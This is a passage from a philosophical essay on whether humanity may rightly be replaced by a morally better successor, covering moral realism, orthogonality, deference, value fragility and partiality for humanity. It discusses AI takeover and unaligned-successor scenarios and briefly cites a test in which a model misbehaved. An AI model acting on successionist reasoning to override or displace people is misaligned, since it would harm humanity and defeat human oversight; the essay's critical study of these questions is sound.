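According to moral realism, some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. If torturing children for fun is wrong in this way, it would be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with mathematical truths. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance that humans and AI would also agree about right and wrong.

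If moral realism is true, a successor could be better than humanity even if every human thought it worse. Advocates of replacement could then treat humanity's reluctance to be replaced as a mistake. But realism leaves open which moral claims are true. It may be that happiness makes the world better whoever enjoys it, or that every species has a special duty to its own members, which would be an equally objective reason against replacement. A realist can also reject the idea of a cosmic point of view, as Bernard Williams did, and still hold that cruelty is wrong whether or not anyone notices, just as 7 is prime whether or not anyone notices.

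### Would a more intelligent successor know better?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt that a successor far more intelligent than humans would be the most likely being to discover moral truths, if there are any, and live by them. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. In his example, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth, including the people who gave it the task, into paperclips.

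Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, in a passage quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*. The orthogonality thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, since an agent could plan superbly yet lack the ability to grasp moral facts, just as someone with perfect hearing can be colour-blind. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong supports a narrower version of the thesis with a theoretical agent called AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and works out how to maximize whatever reward its designers specify. The mathematics works equally well whether that reward is noble or silly. AIXI is impractical, but Armstrong argues that agents with almost any goal are physically possible too.

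The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, objects that people who accept the thesis in practice can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make anyone more moral. He also notes that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. But two Nobel Prize-winning physicists, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis, and many of their colleagues were Jewish and so had a reason to oppose Hitler that was unrelated to intelligence. All these scientists were also human, and nearly all humans start with some sympathy for others. Education can show a sympathetic person who is suffering and why, but it may not make a mind that never cared about others more moral.

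Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects two arguments that a superintelligence must have good goals. One is that intelligence and skill at moral reasoning depend on each other. Dung replies that this misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. A successful swindler, for example, may understand better than most people what honesty requires and still not want to be honest.

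The other argument combines moral realism with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Dung thinks the argument misunderstands what internalism implies. That motivation may be too weak to prevent the act, as when someone who believes eating meat is wrong orders a steak. Sekatskaya also separates recognising a duty from carrying it out, because people can break moral laws but not physical ones.

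None of this makes an evil superintelligence likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that an unfriendly AI being possible doesn't make it probable, let alone certain. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are absolutely separate. That may be a fair criticism of some forecasts of disaster. But the argument that a successor would be better because it would be more intelligent works only if intelligence reliably brings good values, and the evidence from present AI is not encouraging. The small amount of ethical advice that nearly ended one model's misbehaviour in Kutasov and colleagues' tests probably didn't make it much more intelligent, so its conduct depended heavily on something other than intelligence.

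A morally wiser successor might not favour replacing humanity. The people most admired for their goodness tend to put others' interests before their own, so a successor like them might insist that humans keep the Earth. Sekatskaya points out that an AI would have a duty to disobey its designers if it discovered that their values were objectively wrong. By the same reasoning, a successor whose human designers told it to replace humanity ought to refuse if doing so would be wrong.

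### Deferring to a successor's judgement

Humans might be unable to follow a successor's moral reasoning and would then have to decide whether to trust it. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues that on questions of moral status people should defer to sincere beings with much greater cognitive powers, as students defer to better mathematicians. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because people with superior mathematical judgement do. He relies on the philosopher Michael Smith's account of moral truth, on which true moral claims are the ones people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. Nobody will meet those conditions, but Agar thinks enhanced beings would come closer to them than humans do.

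The ethicist David Wasserman replied that this belief in moral enlightenment was extreme even for a moral realist. Smith had pointed only to gradual agreement on issues such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. Someone can believe in slow, halting progress without expecting experts to settle moral questions as they settle mathematical ones. Wasserman also doubted that enhanced beings would be likely to conclude, in good faith, that they had a higher moral status than humans.

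Wasserman's doubt about the comparison seems right, because less able reasoners can check a mathematical claim for themselves. Anyone who doubts Agar's example, that 0.999… equals 1, can call the number *x* and multiply it by ten, so that 10*x* = 9.999…. Subtracting *x* leaves 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. No comparable test would show humans that a successor's moral reasoning was sound, and a successor judging whether it should replace humanity would stand to gain from the answer. The history of slavery also fits the comparison badly. Much of the case against slavery came from people who had been enslaved, such as Frederick Douglass, while many of the best-educated people of the time owned slaves.

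Rakić (2015), in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, takes deference much further. He argues that morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than existing humans, and he defines "postpersons" as morally enhanced. He concludes that if postpersons decided to annihilate humanity, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to humans' wish to go on living. He considers such a decision unlikely, partly because postpersons would probably feel a duty to the people who had made their existence possible.

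This conclusion doesn't follow. A grandmaster generally makes better moves than a beginner, but may still blunder in a position where the beginner sees the right move. Rakić would have to show that postpersons are never wrong when they disagree with humans, and his definition doesn't guarantee that. His postpersons differ from humans mainly in that they always act on their moral beliefs. An inquisitor who believed in burning heretics would do more harm if he always acted on that belief.

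Even a reliable expert's judgment might not be enough reason for humanity to accept being replaced. Fritz's *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* describes the view that basing one's moral beliefs on other people's is distinctively problematic. A juror who votes to convict because the other eleven seem cleverer has not done her job, even if the defendant is guilty. Humanity would be in a similar position if it agreed to disappear for reasons that no human could understand.

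### If values depend on those who hold them

Anti-realists deny that any moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims presuppose objective values and are all false because no such values exist. "The successor would be morally better" and "humanity would be morally better" would then both be false. Other anti-realists think moral claims can be true relative to a culture, or to what follows from a person's own values. In their view, a successor can be better only by the standard of some culture or person.

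Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has influenced what humans value. People who cared for their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, which helps explain why most humans now consider both good. Creatures with a different history might have judged differently. Darwin suggested that if humans had grown up in the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would feel morally obliged to kill their brothers.

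Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent moral truths. If selection shaped human values independently of those truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people had ended up believing them. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, but Street thinks science has a better explanation: caring for children helped people leave descendants whether or not it was objectively good. She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what creatures already value.

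Realists can answer that evolved minds have discovered many facts that were useless to their ancestors, such as those about enormous prime numbers, and that reasoning has led some people to care about animals they will never meet. Street replies that moral reasoning tests some value judgements against others, and selection has influenced all of them. Sekatskaya notes that philosophers still dispute whether the human moral sense tracks anything real.

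The dilemma is a problem for anyone who says that a successor without cruelty would be objectively better, because that claim relies on the human judgement that cruelty is bad, which also has an evolutionary history. Asking an AI instead would not avoid the problem. A model trained on human writing learns values that natural selection helped to form, and further training pushes it towards whatever its developers reward. A realist would need some reason to think that either process leads to moral truth.

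If the anti-realists are right, advocates of replacement can't overrule humanity's standard by appealing to one that is independent of anyone's values. They can still try to persuade people that replacement follows from values they already hold, such as compassion. But if people still hated the idea after thinking it through, there would be no independent standard by which they were mistaken.

### Which human standard?

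Humans don't share one standard. A Jain who avoids harming insects, a cattle rancher and a utilitarian would probably disagree about whether gentle machines should have the Earth. A vote might not show which future is better. Most Europeans in 1700 would probably have voted against a future in which women held office, and few people today would take that as evidence that such a future was worse.

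One remedy is to use the values that people would hold after reflection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method that aims at "reflective equilibrium". A person compares general principles with judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Suppose Maria believes that a happier population is always better, and also that painlessly replacing her son with a happier boy would make the world worse. She could give up the principle or decide that love has distorted her judgement about her son. Another parent with the same beliefs might choose differently, so the two could reflect carefully and still disagree about whether to replace humanity.

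Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed a more ambitious version in 2004 as a goal for superintelligent AI. Humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on these wishes where they converged. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal attributes all moral disagreement to misunderstanding, too little thinking or impulses that people's best selves would reject. The paper argues instead that human moralities have no shared core.

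The objection isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky's definition covers only the wishes that converge. But if some people's extrapolated selves would welcome a successor and others would reject it, the procedure doesn't settle whether replacement is justified. It is also unclear how far the extrapolation should go. People who knew vastly more, thought a million times faster and had outgrown their faults might count as posthuman, and their standard might hardly differ from a successor's.

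*Eigenism* judges the future as a trustee of existing society would, without appealing to idealised people or comparing detached possible worlds. Such a trustee could welcome AIs that had become part of that society, but could hardly approve of giving everything to strangers. This protects humanity mostly through the choice of judge, and a successionist can ask why the judge should be a trustee for people who happen to exist already.

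### The successor's own standard

A successor might also judge humanity. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) considers three things a superintelligence might judge us on: how morally humans behaved when they developed AI, how much they helped to bring the superintelligence about, and what intrinsic value humanity has. The first two concern what humans did for AI, which few people would count among the main things that make humanity good or bad.

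Suppose that humans and a successor each give both civilisations a score out of 10:

| | By human values | By the successor's values |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 8 | 3 |
| Successor | 5 | 9 |

If the successor claims the Earth because it is better, and humans refuse because they think they are better, both arguments are circular, since each assumes values that the other side rejects.

The result of adding the scores depends on the scales used, because nothing makes a point on one scale worth the same as a point on the other. Here the successor wins by 14 to 11. If humans had scored out of 100, with exactly the same opinions, humanity would win by 83 to 59. If each side gave 1 to the civilisation it preferred and 0 to the other, the two civilisations would tie. Choosing between these methods means deciding how much each standard should count, which adding the scores was supposed to settle.

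Counting the successor's opinion equally would also reward vanity. Engineers could build a successor that rated itself 10 and humanity 0. It would win 15 to 8 under the original method, a much larger margin, without being any kinder or happier than the successor in the table.

Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that metaethics doesn't break the deadlock either. The paper considers a superintelligence whose moral verdicts humans find alien or incomprehensible. Relativists often defend tolerance by pointing out that we would probably share another culture's verdicts if we had grown up in it, but Lu replies that no human can truly imagine growing up as a superintelligence. Relativists also have no way to settle a dispute in which one side must give way, such as whether humanity survives. Realists have reason to trust the superintelligence, since it would be more likely than humans to discover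 moral facts. Lu warns that this trust could endanger humanity if the superintelligence turned out to care about something like stabilising the galaxy.

People deciding whether to permit replacement still have to use values they can understand and accept. They needn't ignore the successor's values, because human values can include respect for other beings' aims. A woman who finds train-spotting dull can still be glad that her brother enjoys it. The circularity of judging a successor by its own standard matters only when that standard disagrees with human ones. If the successor also counted as better by human values, humans could not object that it was using the wrong standard.

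### How similar its values would have to be

A successor could score well by human values without having exactly the same values as humans. But Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherits the details of human morality, including human ideas about how morality should change. He has no objection to strange bodies or incomprehensible hobbies, and he would count a galaxy full of beings unlike humans, enjoying pleasures he can't imagine, as a success.

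Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. He doesn't expect human boredom to appear in other minds by itself. He thinks most agents that maximise something would explore only as long as it was useful, then keep repeating the best option they had found. Another mind might care about pleasant feelings but not about what they refer to, and so enjoy the feeling of having helped a friend without ever helping one. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them.

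Some people think it would be more open-minded to let the future develop without human values. Yudkowsky answers that open-mindedness is itself a human value, and that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't share it. Improving on human morality requires a standard for what counts as better, and he thinks only human brains contain one.

These examples show that some omissions would be fatal, though Yudkowsky accepts that others would not. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation, which means pursuing a goal as far as possible. An invented example shows why the optimisation has to be extreme. Suppose a world has 100 units of resources to spend on pleasure and novelty, and its value to humans is √(pleasure × novelty), so neither is worth anything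 without the other. Humans would spend 50 on each, for a value of 50. Now suppose a successor cares only about pleasure, and humans split whatever resources it does not control equally between pleasure and novelty.

| Share the successor controls | Pleasure | Novelty | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 45 | 49.7 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 95 | 5 | 21.8 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

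The successor has the same values in every row, but they do little harm until it controls most of the resources. If the formula for human value simply added pleasure and novelty, the successor could take everything and humans would lose nothing by their own standard. Value is fragile in this model only because each good has value only alongside the other, and one agent can become powerful enough to eliminate one of them. Replacement would remove humans as a check on that power, though successors with different values might still have to compromise with one another.

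Carlsmith also notes that the theoretical arguments for fragility could apply to differences between humans. Your neighbour's values probably differ a little from yours, so if slight differences led to disaster under extreme optimisation, you would have reason to fear a future your neighbour controlled. Fragility is therefore a better argument against letting anyone control everything than for preferring humans to AI.

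Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* examines how agents with different values should relate to one another. It starts from the fear that advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species, more powerful than humans. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's outlook as "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. He sympathises with much of it and is also sceptical of moral realism. But he observes that such mistrust can make people want extreme control over the universe, which is what Yudkowsky fears AI will want. If humans demanded that much control, any being with different values would have the same reason to fear them.

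In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its human operators want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction counts as 0 and a future with aligned AI as 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future has to be worth more than 90.

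Christiano warns against confusing sympathy for an AI with approval of its goals. An AI that can suffer deserves decent treatment, but that doesn't show it would use the universe well. He thinks it would be as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some equivalent of profit as to imagine strange new art filling the galaxies, as people who think of AI as humanity's child may do.

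Christiano nevertheless believes that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In an example he admits is far-fetched, humans simulate the Earth until evolution produces a new civilisation, check that it is kind, and hand over the real world. He thinks it probably wouldn't matter if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones, because goodness doesn't seem to depend on such details. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary, describes such a successor as morally valuable by its own lights and even by ours. Christiano guessed that unaligned successors might recover 25% of the value that humanity would lose by failing to align AI, but said further thought could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%.

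Some writers think even this is too pessimistic. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect unaligned AI to produce little of value are often picturing a paperclip maximiser. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects AIs to share most human social and moral concepts because they learn from human data, and would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would human children. Developers don't currently write an AI's goals from scratch, which supports his view. But minds can share a concept and disagree about its importance, as a butcher and a vegetarian do with animal suffering. A model could also imitate the many villains in human writing. And giving AIs some control of the future does not require replacing anyone.

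Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking about what makes a future good and hand over control later if they still wanted to. This argument is weaker if waiting is dangerous. On the same scale of 0 to 100, if waiting carried a 50% risk of extinction and otherwise led to aligned AI, it would have an expected value of 50. A successor whose future was worth 60 would then be the better choice.

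## Whether humans may favour humanity over something better

A successor might be kinder, happier and more inventive than humans, with no values that a thoughtful person would reject. Humans might still want to keep the Earth for themselves, even if the successor was better by their own standards. People often favour what is theirs over something they admit is better. Nobody thinks a mother should swap her son for the boy next door, even if she knows that the other boy is cleverer and better behaved.

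The philosophers Bernard Williams and G. A. Cohen both defended something like a preference for humanity over better successors. Williams appealed to people's loyalty to their own species, whereas Cohen thought we have reason to keep many kinds of valuable things once they exist.

### Williams and the human prejudice

Williams denied that anything matters from the point of view of the universe, because he thought the universe had no point of view. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he traces the opposite belief to Christianity and the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that humans had some definite importance in the scheme of things. He still sees traces of it in people who conclude from the size of the galaxy that human life is absurd. He thinks they are wrong to feel that humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance, because no such test exists.

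Williams thinks that humans' importance to one another is reason enough to favour humanity. Someone who favours human beings doesn't have to claim that they matter more than other creatures in absolute terms, just as a man who loves his wife doesn't have to claim that she is the best woman in the world.

Critics call this favouritism speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. The best known critic is Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher who has campaigned for animals since the 1970s. Singer is a personist. He thinks killing a person is especially serious, whatever the person's species, and he defines a person as a being that is aware of itself as existing over time.

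Williams replies that "it's a human being" works as a basic reason. When people hear that there are human beings inside a burning building, they send help without asking how rational or self-aware those inside are, and they don't usually add a further justification. Racists, by contrast, have seldom used race as a basic reason. When they had to justify themselves, they usually added some false claim about intelligence or morals.

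People who claim that humans matter more than other creatures could cite language, science and literature, but Williams would ask why these are better than the achievements of insects, whose variety is one of the most spectacular results of evolution. He thinks the only honest answer is that human achievements matter more to us. Personists value self-awareness and reason, and most people also value being human, but neither set of values is "cheered on by the universe", so personists have no better justification for theirs.

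The argument matters for replacement because Shiller's successors would have every capacity that personists care about. A personist therefore has no basic reason to prefer humans to them, whereas Williams has one. But so far he has shown only that his position is as defensible as the personist's, not that it is better. He accepts that the difference from racism doesn't prove that preferring humans is acceptable, and a gangster could also treat "he's one of ours" as a basic reason.

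Williams has a separate argument against judging humanity from outside. Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer, an imaginary figure who knows about all the suffering in the world and responds to it equally. Williams thinks that taking in all that suffering for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let it guide their actions would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that people have to care unequally to stay sane.

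Singer and Savulescu both objected that an ideal observer would notice happiness as well as suffering. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha says he would not create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Grau thinks an observer who really felt everyone's suffering would be too tormented to take much consolation from the pleasures.

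He may be right about how the observer would feel, but those feelings are a poor guide to whether the world is worth keeping. Fair judgement doesn't require feeling everything. A hospital manager can allocate beds fairly without sharing every patient's pain, and sharing it would probably make her worse at the job. People can therefore compare humanity with a successor impartially, even if they couldn't be impartial throughout their lives.

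### The aliens who would remove us

Williams ends by imagining several kinds of visitors from space. Some want to eat us, and he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights rather than simply defend ourselves. Others are kind and want to live very close to us, but they are unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms. Still others are good-looking, benevolent and much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's species causes trouble, so they would painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

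Finally, he supposes that these wise and fair-minded aliens study our history and decide that we can't be reformed. They conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone.

This closely resembles the argument for replacement, but the superior beings are visitors who may not want to live here afterwards. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The collaborators rely on moral principles they share with the aliens. Those principles might not support removing humanity, but if the aliens thought they did, a collaborator who hesitated could not rule out that the hesitation was just another self-serving prejudice.

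The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species. According to Williams, people already use this ethical idea whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They rarely need to spell it out, because no other animal on Earth can argue on behalf of its own species. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Singer, whom Grau quotes, answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a well-informed and fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks people should overcome their tribal instinct and accept it.

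This is consistent, but it assumes that loyalty can't be part of what is right. Most people think a daughter does right when she looks after her own father instead of a needier stranger. Williams's question has a weakness too, because anyone could ask it of a soldier in an unjust war, and his answer wouldn't show that he ought to fight.

Savulescu answers that humans could resist the aliens out of self-interest even if morality required them to give way, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether people who believe in universal moral principles could morally justify resisting. Savulescu also allows that people might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

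Personists have a better answer. The humans whom the aliens want to remove are persons, and a personist can hold that persons have a right not to be killed, however much the world would improve without them. A utilitarian like Singer can't treat that right as basic, but the many personists who aren't utilitarians can, so they can oppose a massacre without any special loyalty to their species.

Loyalty to humanity therefore matters most if humanity ends peacefully. If everyone stopped having children and left the Earth to a successor, no one would have died early. Someone who still objected would need a reason beyond the rights of individuals, and the human prejudice might be that reason.

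Williams also observes that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't try to explain why. Humans dominate every other animal but would be the weaker side in a dispute with a far more capable successor. Someone with this attitude might therefore disapprove of human solidarity when it is used to defend factory farming, but admire it in humans who resist such a successor.

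### Whether species is an arbitrary category

Savulescu, in a reply to Williams subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", denies that the human prejudice differs in structure from racism. He argues that racists happen to give bad reasons for their prejudice, but could treat race as a basic reason, as Williams treats being human. Grau answers that Williams was describing how the two attitudes actually work, and that a fact about people can be deep even if it could have been otherwise.

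That defends the description, but a racist who gave no reasons would still be wrong. A preference isn't acceptable just because it is basic, so Williams needs another way to distinguish loyalty to humanity from loyalty to a race.

Williams does identify a difference between species and race. Women and people of colour can dispute how white men treat them, so a white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Williams thinks that is the only question there could be with animals. The difference is real as things are now, but a posthuman successor could also dispute how humans treat it. Williams himself says that people who met intelligent aliens and thought only about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

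Savulescu's favourite objection is that species is an arbitrary category. Being human means having certain chromosomes or being able to breed with certain animals, and he sees no moral significance in either. He imagines discovering that half the people in the world are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he infers that species can't matter to us.

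Grau replies that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which people had long before they knew about genes. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu. The silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, so our calm reaction to them doesn't show that being human is unimportant to us.

This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it makes the human prejudice less useful as an argument against replacement. If silicon neighbours can be human in the everyday sense, perhaps the same is true of artificial beings who grow up in human families, laugh at the same jokes and cry at their grandparents' funerals. Loyalty to humanity would then be a reason to oppose some successors but not others. It would be strongest against the beings least like us, whose merits we would also find hardest to judge.

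### What people value in one another

Savulescu thinks people who say they value humans really value persons. He points out that doctors and families sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) change Williams's example so that the humans in the burning building are permanently unconscious. They doubt that anyone would use as many resources as possible to save them.

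Grau denies that disconnecting a feeding tube clearly shows that people don't value the patient's life. He also mentions practices that personism has trouble explaining. The philosopher Cora Diamond, for example, points out that we don't eat our dead. People who eat pork would be horrified to eat a dead neighbour, even though the neighbour is no more self-aware than a dead pig. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson observes that every child has a right to learn a language, but a chimpanzee doesn't, even if it is clever enough to learn one.

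McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends moral individualism, the view that how we may treat a creature depends on its characteristics, not its species. He admits that individualists struggle to justify treating dead humans differently from dead animals, and asks whether this is a reason to doubt the theory or the practice. Diamond thinks that McMahan and Singer have misunderstood Williams.

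The customs suggest that people value something in humans besides their mental capacities, but they don't show that humanity has to continue. A successor could follow the customs by burying the last human with full honours and not eating her body, and humanity would still have ended.

Savulescu's remaining objection is that Williams, on Savulescu's reading, makes every reason depend on what a person happens to want, so parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to look after them. Savulescu thinks there is reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, whether or not anyone cares about it.

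Grau considers this unfair. Williams thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from their existing motivations, could lead them to do it. But those motivations include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires, and deliberation and imagination can change them. A neglectful father who would come to care about his son if he deliberated soundly already has a reason to care. He would lack that reason only if no amount of sound deliberation could move him.

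Grau also replies that if some reasons are independent of everyone's motivations, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. Moral realism therefore doesn't settle the matter against Williams. Savulescu would have to show that the independent reasons favour persons and ignore species, and Grau says Savulescu offers no specific argument for that. Grau doesn't show that they favour humanity either, so both sides still rely on what people find they care about when they consider examples.

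### Cohen on keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He describes two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond how much value it contains.

In particular valuing, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose builders could put up an even more magnificent pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and using the same spot. Someone who values the existing pyramid in Cohen's way has a reason to refuse the replacement, even though the new pyramid would be better.

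In personal valuing, a person values a thing because of its special relation to them. Pugh and colleagues imagine a family whose old dining table is barely usable. The table may have no value in itself, but the family values it because a beloved relative built it, or because they had memorable conversations around it. A new table would be better to eat at, but it wouldn't replace the old one for them.

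Cohen touches on a third conservative idea, that people must accept some things as given rather than try to control everything. This idea alone is little help in deciding which things to accept.

Cohen applied both kinds of valuing to humanity. He thought people have a reason to preserve human beings because they are creatures with a certain kind of value, and an additional reason because "they are us". Only humans could have the additional reason, but a visiting alien could have the first. It might want humanity to survive as a tourist with no connection to Egypt wants the pyramid to survive.

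He said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, and asked whether people should eliminate envy if a genetic change made that possible. He suspected that he felt this way partly because our bad features are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish.

Many people feel this way about their friends. A woman might miss her friend's vanity if it disappeared, because it is part of how he tells stories, but she wouldn't miss his habit of hitting his wife. Since Cohen wanted to keep only some of the bad features, he could consistently have wanted to get rid of cruelty, the fault advocates of replacement complain about most. His remark is therefore a reason to alter humans with care, but it doesn't defend everything they do.

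In a passage Harry quotes, Cohen declined to say how much weight his conservative truth should have against other truths. Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen conceded that a large enough gain could outweigh the conservative bias. A conservative could then welcome the new thing but should also lament what was lost. A slightly better successor would probably not be worth the loss of humanity, but an enormously better one might be.

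Samuel Scheffler's work on valuing supports part of Cohen's case. Scheffler thinks that valuing something normally involves seeing some reason to preserve it. It would be strange for a man to say he valued his village's dialect but see no reason to keep it alive. There are exceptions, since people who love fireworks don't want each one to last for hours, and someone could say that humanity's worth doesn't depend on how long it lasts either. But people don't usually think that way about their languages, traditions or families, which would disappear with humanity.

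Johann Frick used a similar idea in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) to explain why people should want humanity to survive. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is a fitting response to that value. He prefers this reason to the one that more happy people would live if humanity survived. It lets him care about humanity's survival without treating every extra happy life as an improvement to the world.

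Whether Frick's view counts against replacement depends on what gives humanity its value. If its value comes from capacities such as language, moral thought and the ability to make and enjoy art, a successor with the same capacities would have final value too. Opponents of replacement would then need Cohen's claim that a valuable thing isn't interchangeable with another thing valuable in the same way. They could also use it to answer Shiller's reply that designed beings could be more diverse than humans. If a museum burned a Rembrandt to make room for five very different new paintings, it would still have lost the Rembrandt.

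### Other explanations of Cohen's examples

Some philosophers think they don't need to give existing things special treatment to explain why people would keep the old pyramid. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old pyramid has about 4,500 years of history and the new one has none, so the old one may be more valuable after all.

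Humanity has a history that no successor could copy. If that history makes humanity more valuable, it counts in humanity's favour in any comparison. But the dispute would then be an ordinary comparison of values, and a consequentialist would have to choose the successor if it was still better after Homer and the moon landings had been counted.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies on psychology. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and losing those things hurts. So there is a reason to favour something that somebody is attached to over something that nobody is. This explains the old table well, because the family may be attached to it even if it has little value in itself.

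Most people are attached to humanity in some way, so losing it would be painful. But a government that wanted to replace humanity could spend 300 years teaching children to care less about it, and by the end the loss would hurt hardly anyone. If pain were the only thing wrong with ending humanity, this programme would gradually remove the objection. People who find the programme sinister probably think, as Cohen did, that humanity is also worth keeping as the particular thing it is.

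### Is it only status quo bias?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch (1989), some students received a mug and others a chocolate bar, and each student could swap for the other item. About 90% of each group kept what they had been given. In a third group, whose members chose freely between the two, 56% took the mug. The students in the first two groups can't all have had strong tastes that happened to match their gifts, so many must have been favouring what they already had.

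A wish to keep humanity could be the same habit on a larger scale. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to check for it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone says raising people's intelligence would be bad. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. If the person says that would be bad too, they apparently think human intelligence is already at or very near its best possible level. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they have to explain it or be suspected of bias.

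The test only shifts the burden of proof to people who oppose change in either direction, and they sometimes have good reasons. A cook may refuse to add salt or take any out because they have tasted the soup and found it right. Making a change can also take a lot of resources or be dangerous, even when the result would be better.

Someone who opposes making humans less cruel would do badly on the reversal test. Hardly anyone wants humans to be more cruel, and it would be odd if the present amount of cruelty were exactly right. Cohen's package doesn't explain why it would be, unless people need exactly this much cruelty to be the creatures we cherish.

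Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, in which a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors offer a treatment that raises intelligence just enough to cancel out the damage, and people accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Few people would then want a treatment to make themselves less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord ask why it would be bad to choose higher intelligence from the start if it would be good to keep it in that case.

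If gentle, happy successors had lived on Earth for 10,000 years and somebody proposed replacing them with *Homo sapiens*, including its wars and prisons, nearly everyone would be appalled. An advocate of replacement might conclude that people prefer humanity only because it got here first.

Jacob Nebel defended this kind of preference in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism About Value* (2015), arguing that favouring the status quo can be fully rational. One possible justification, he argued, is Cohen's idea that there is special reason to keep existing things of value. On that view, the order of arrival matters, so humans have reason to keep humanity, while people in the imaginary world have reason to keep the successors.

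Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let humanity have a value of 100 and the successor a value of 110, and let a conservative add 20 for whichever already exists:

| | Humanity's total | Successor's total | Which to keep or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans already exist | 120 | 110 | Humanity |
| The successor already exists | 100 | 130 | The successor |
| Humans already exist, but the successor's value is 150 | 120 | 150 | The successor |

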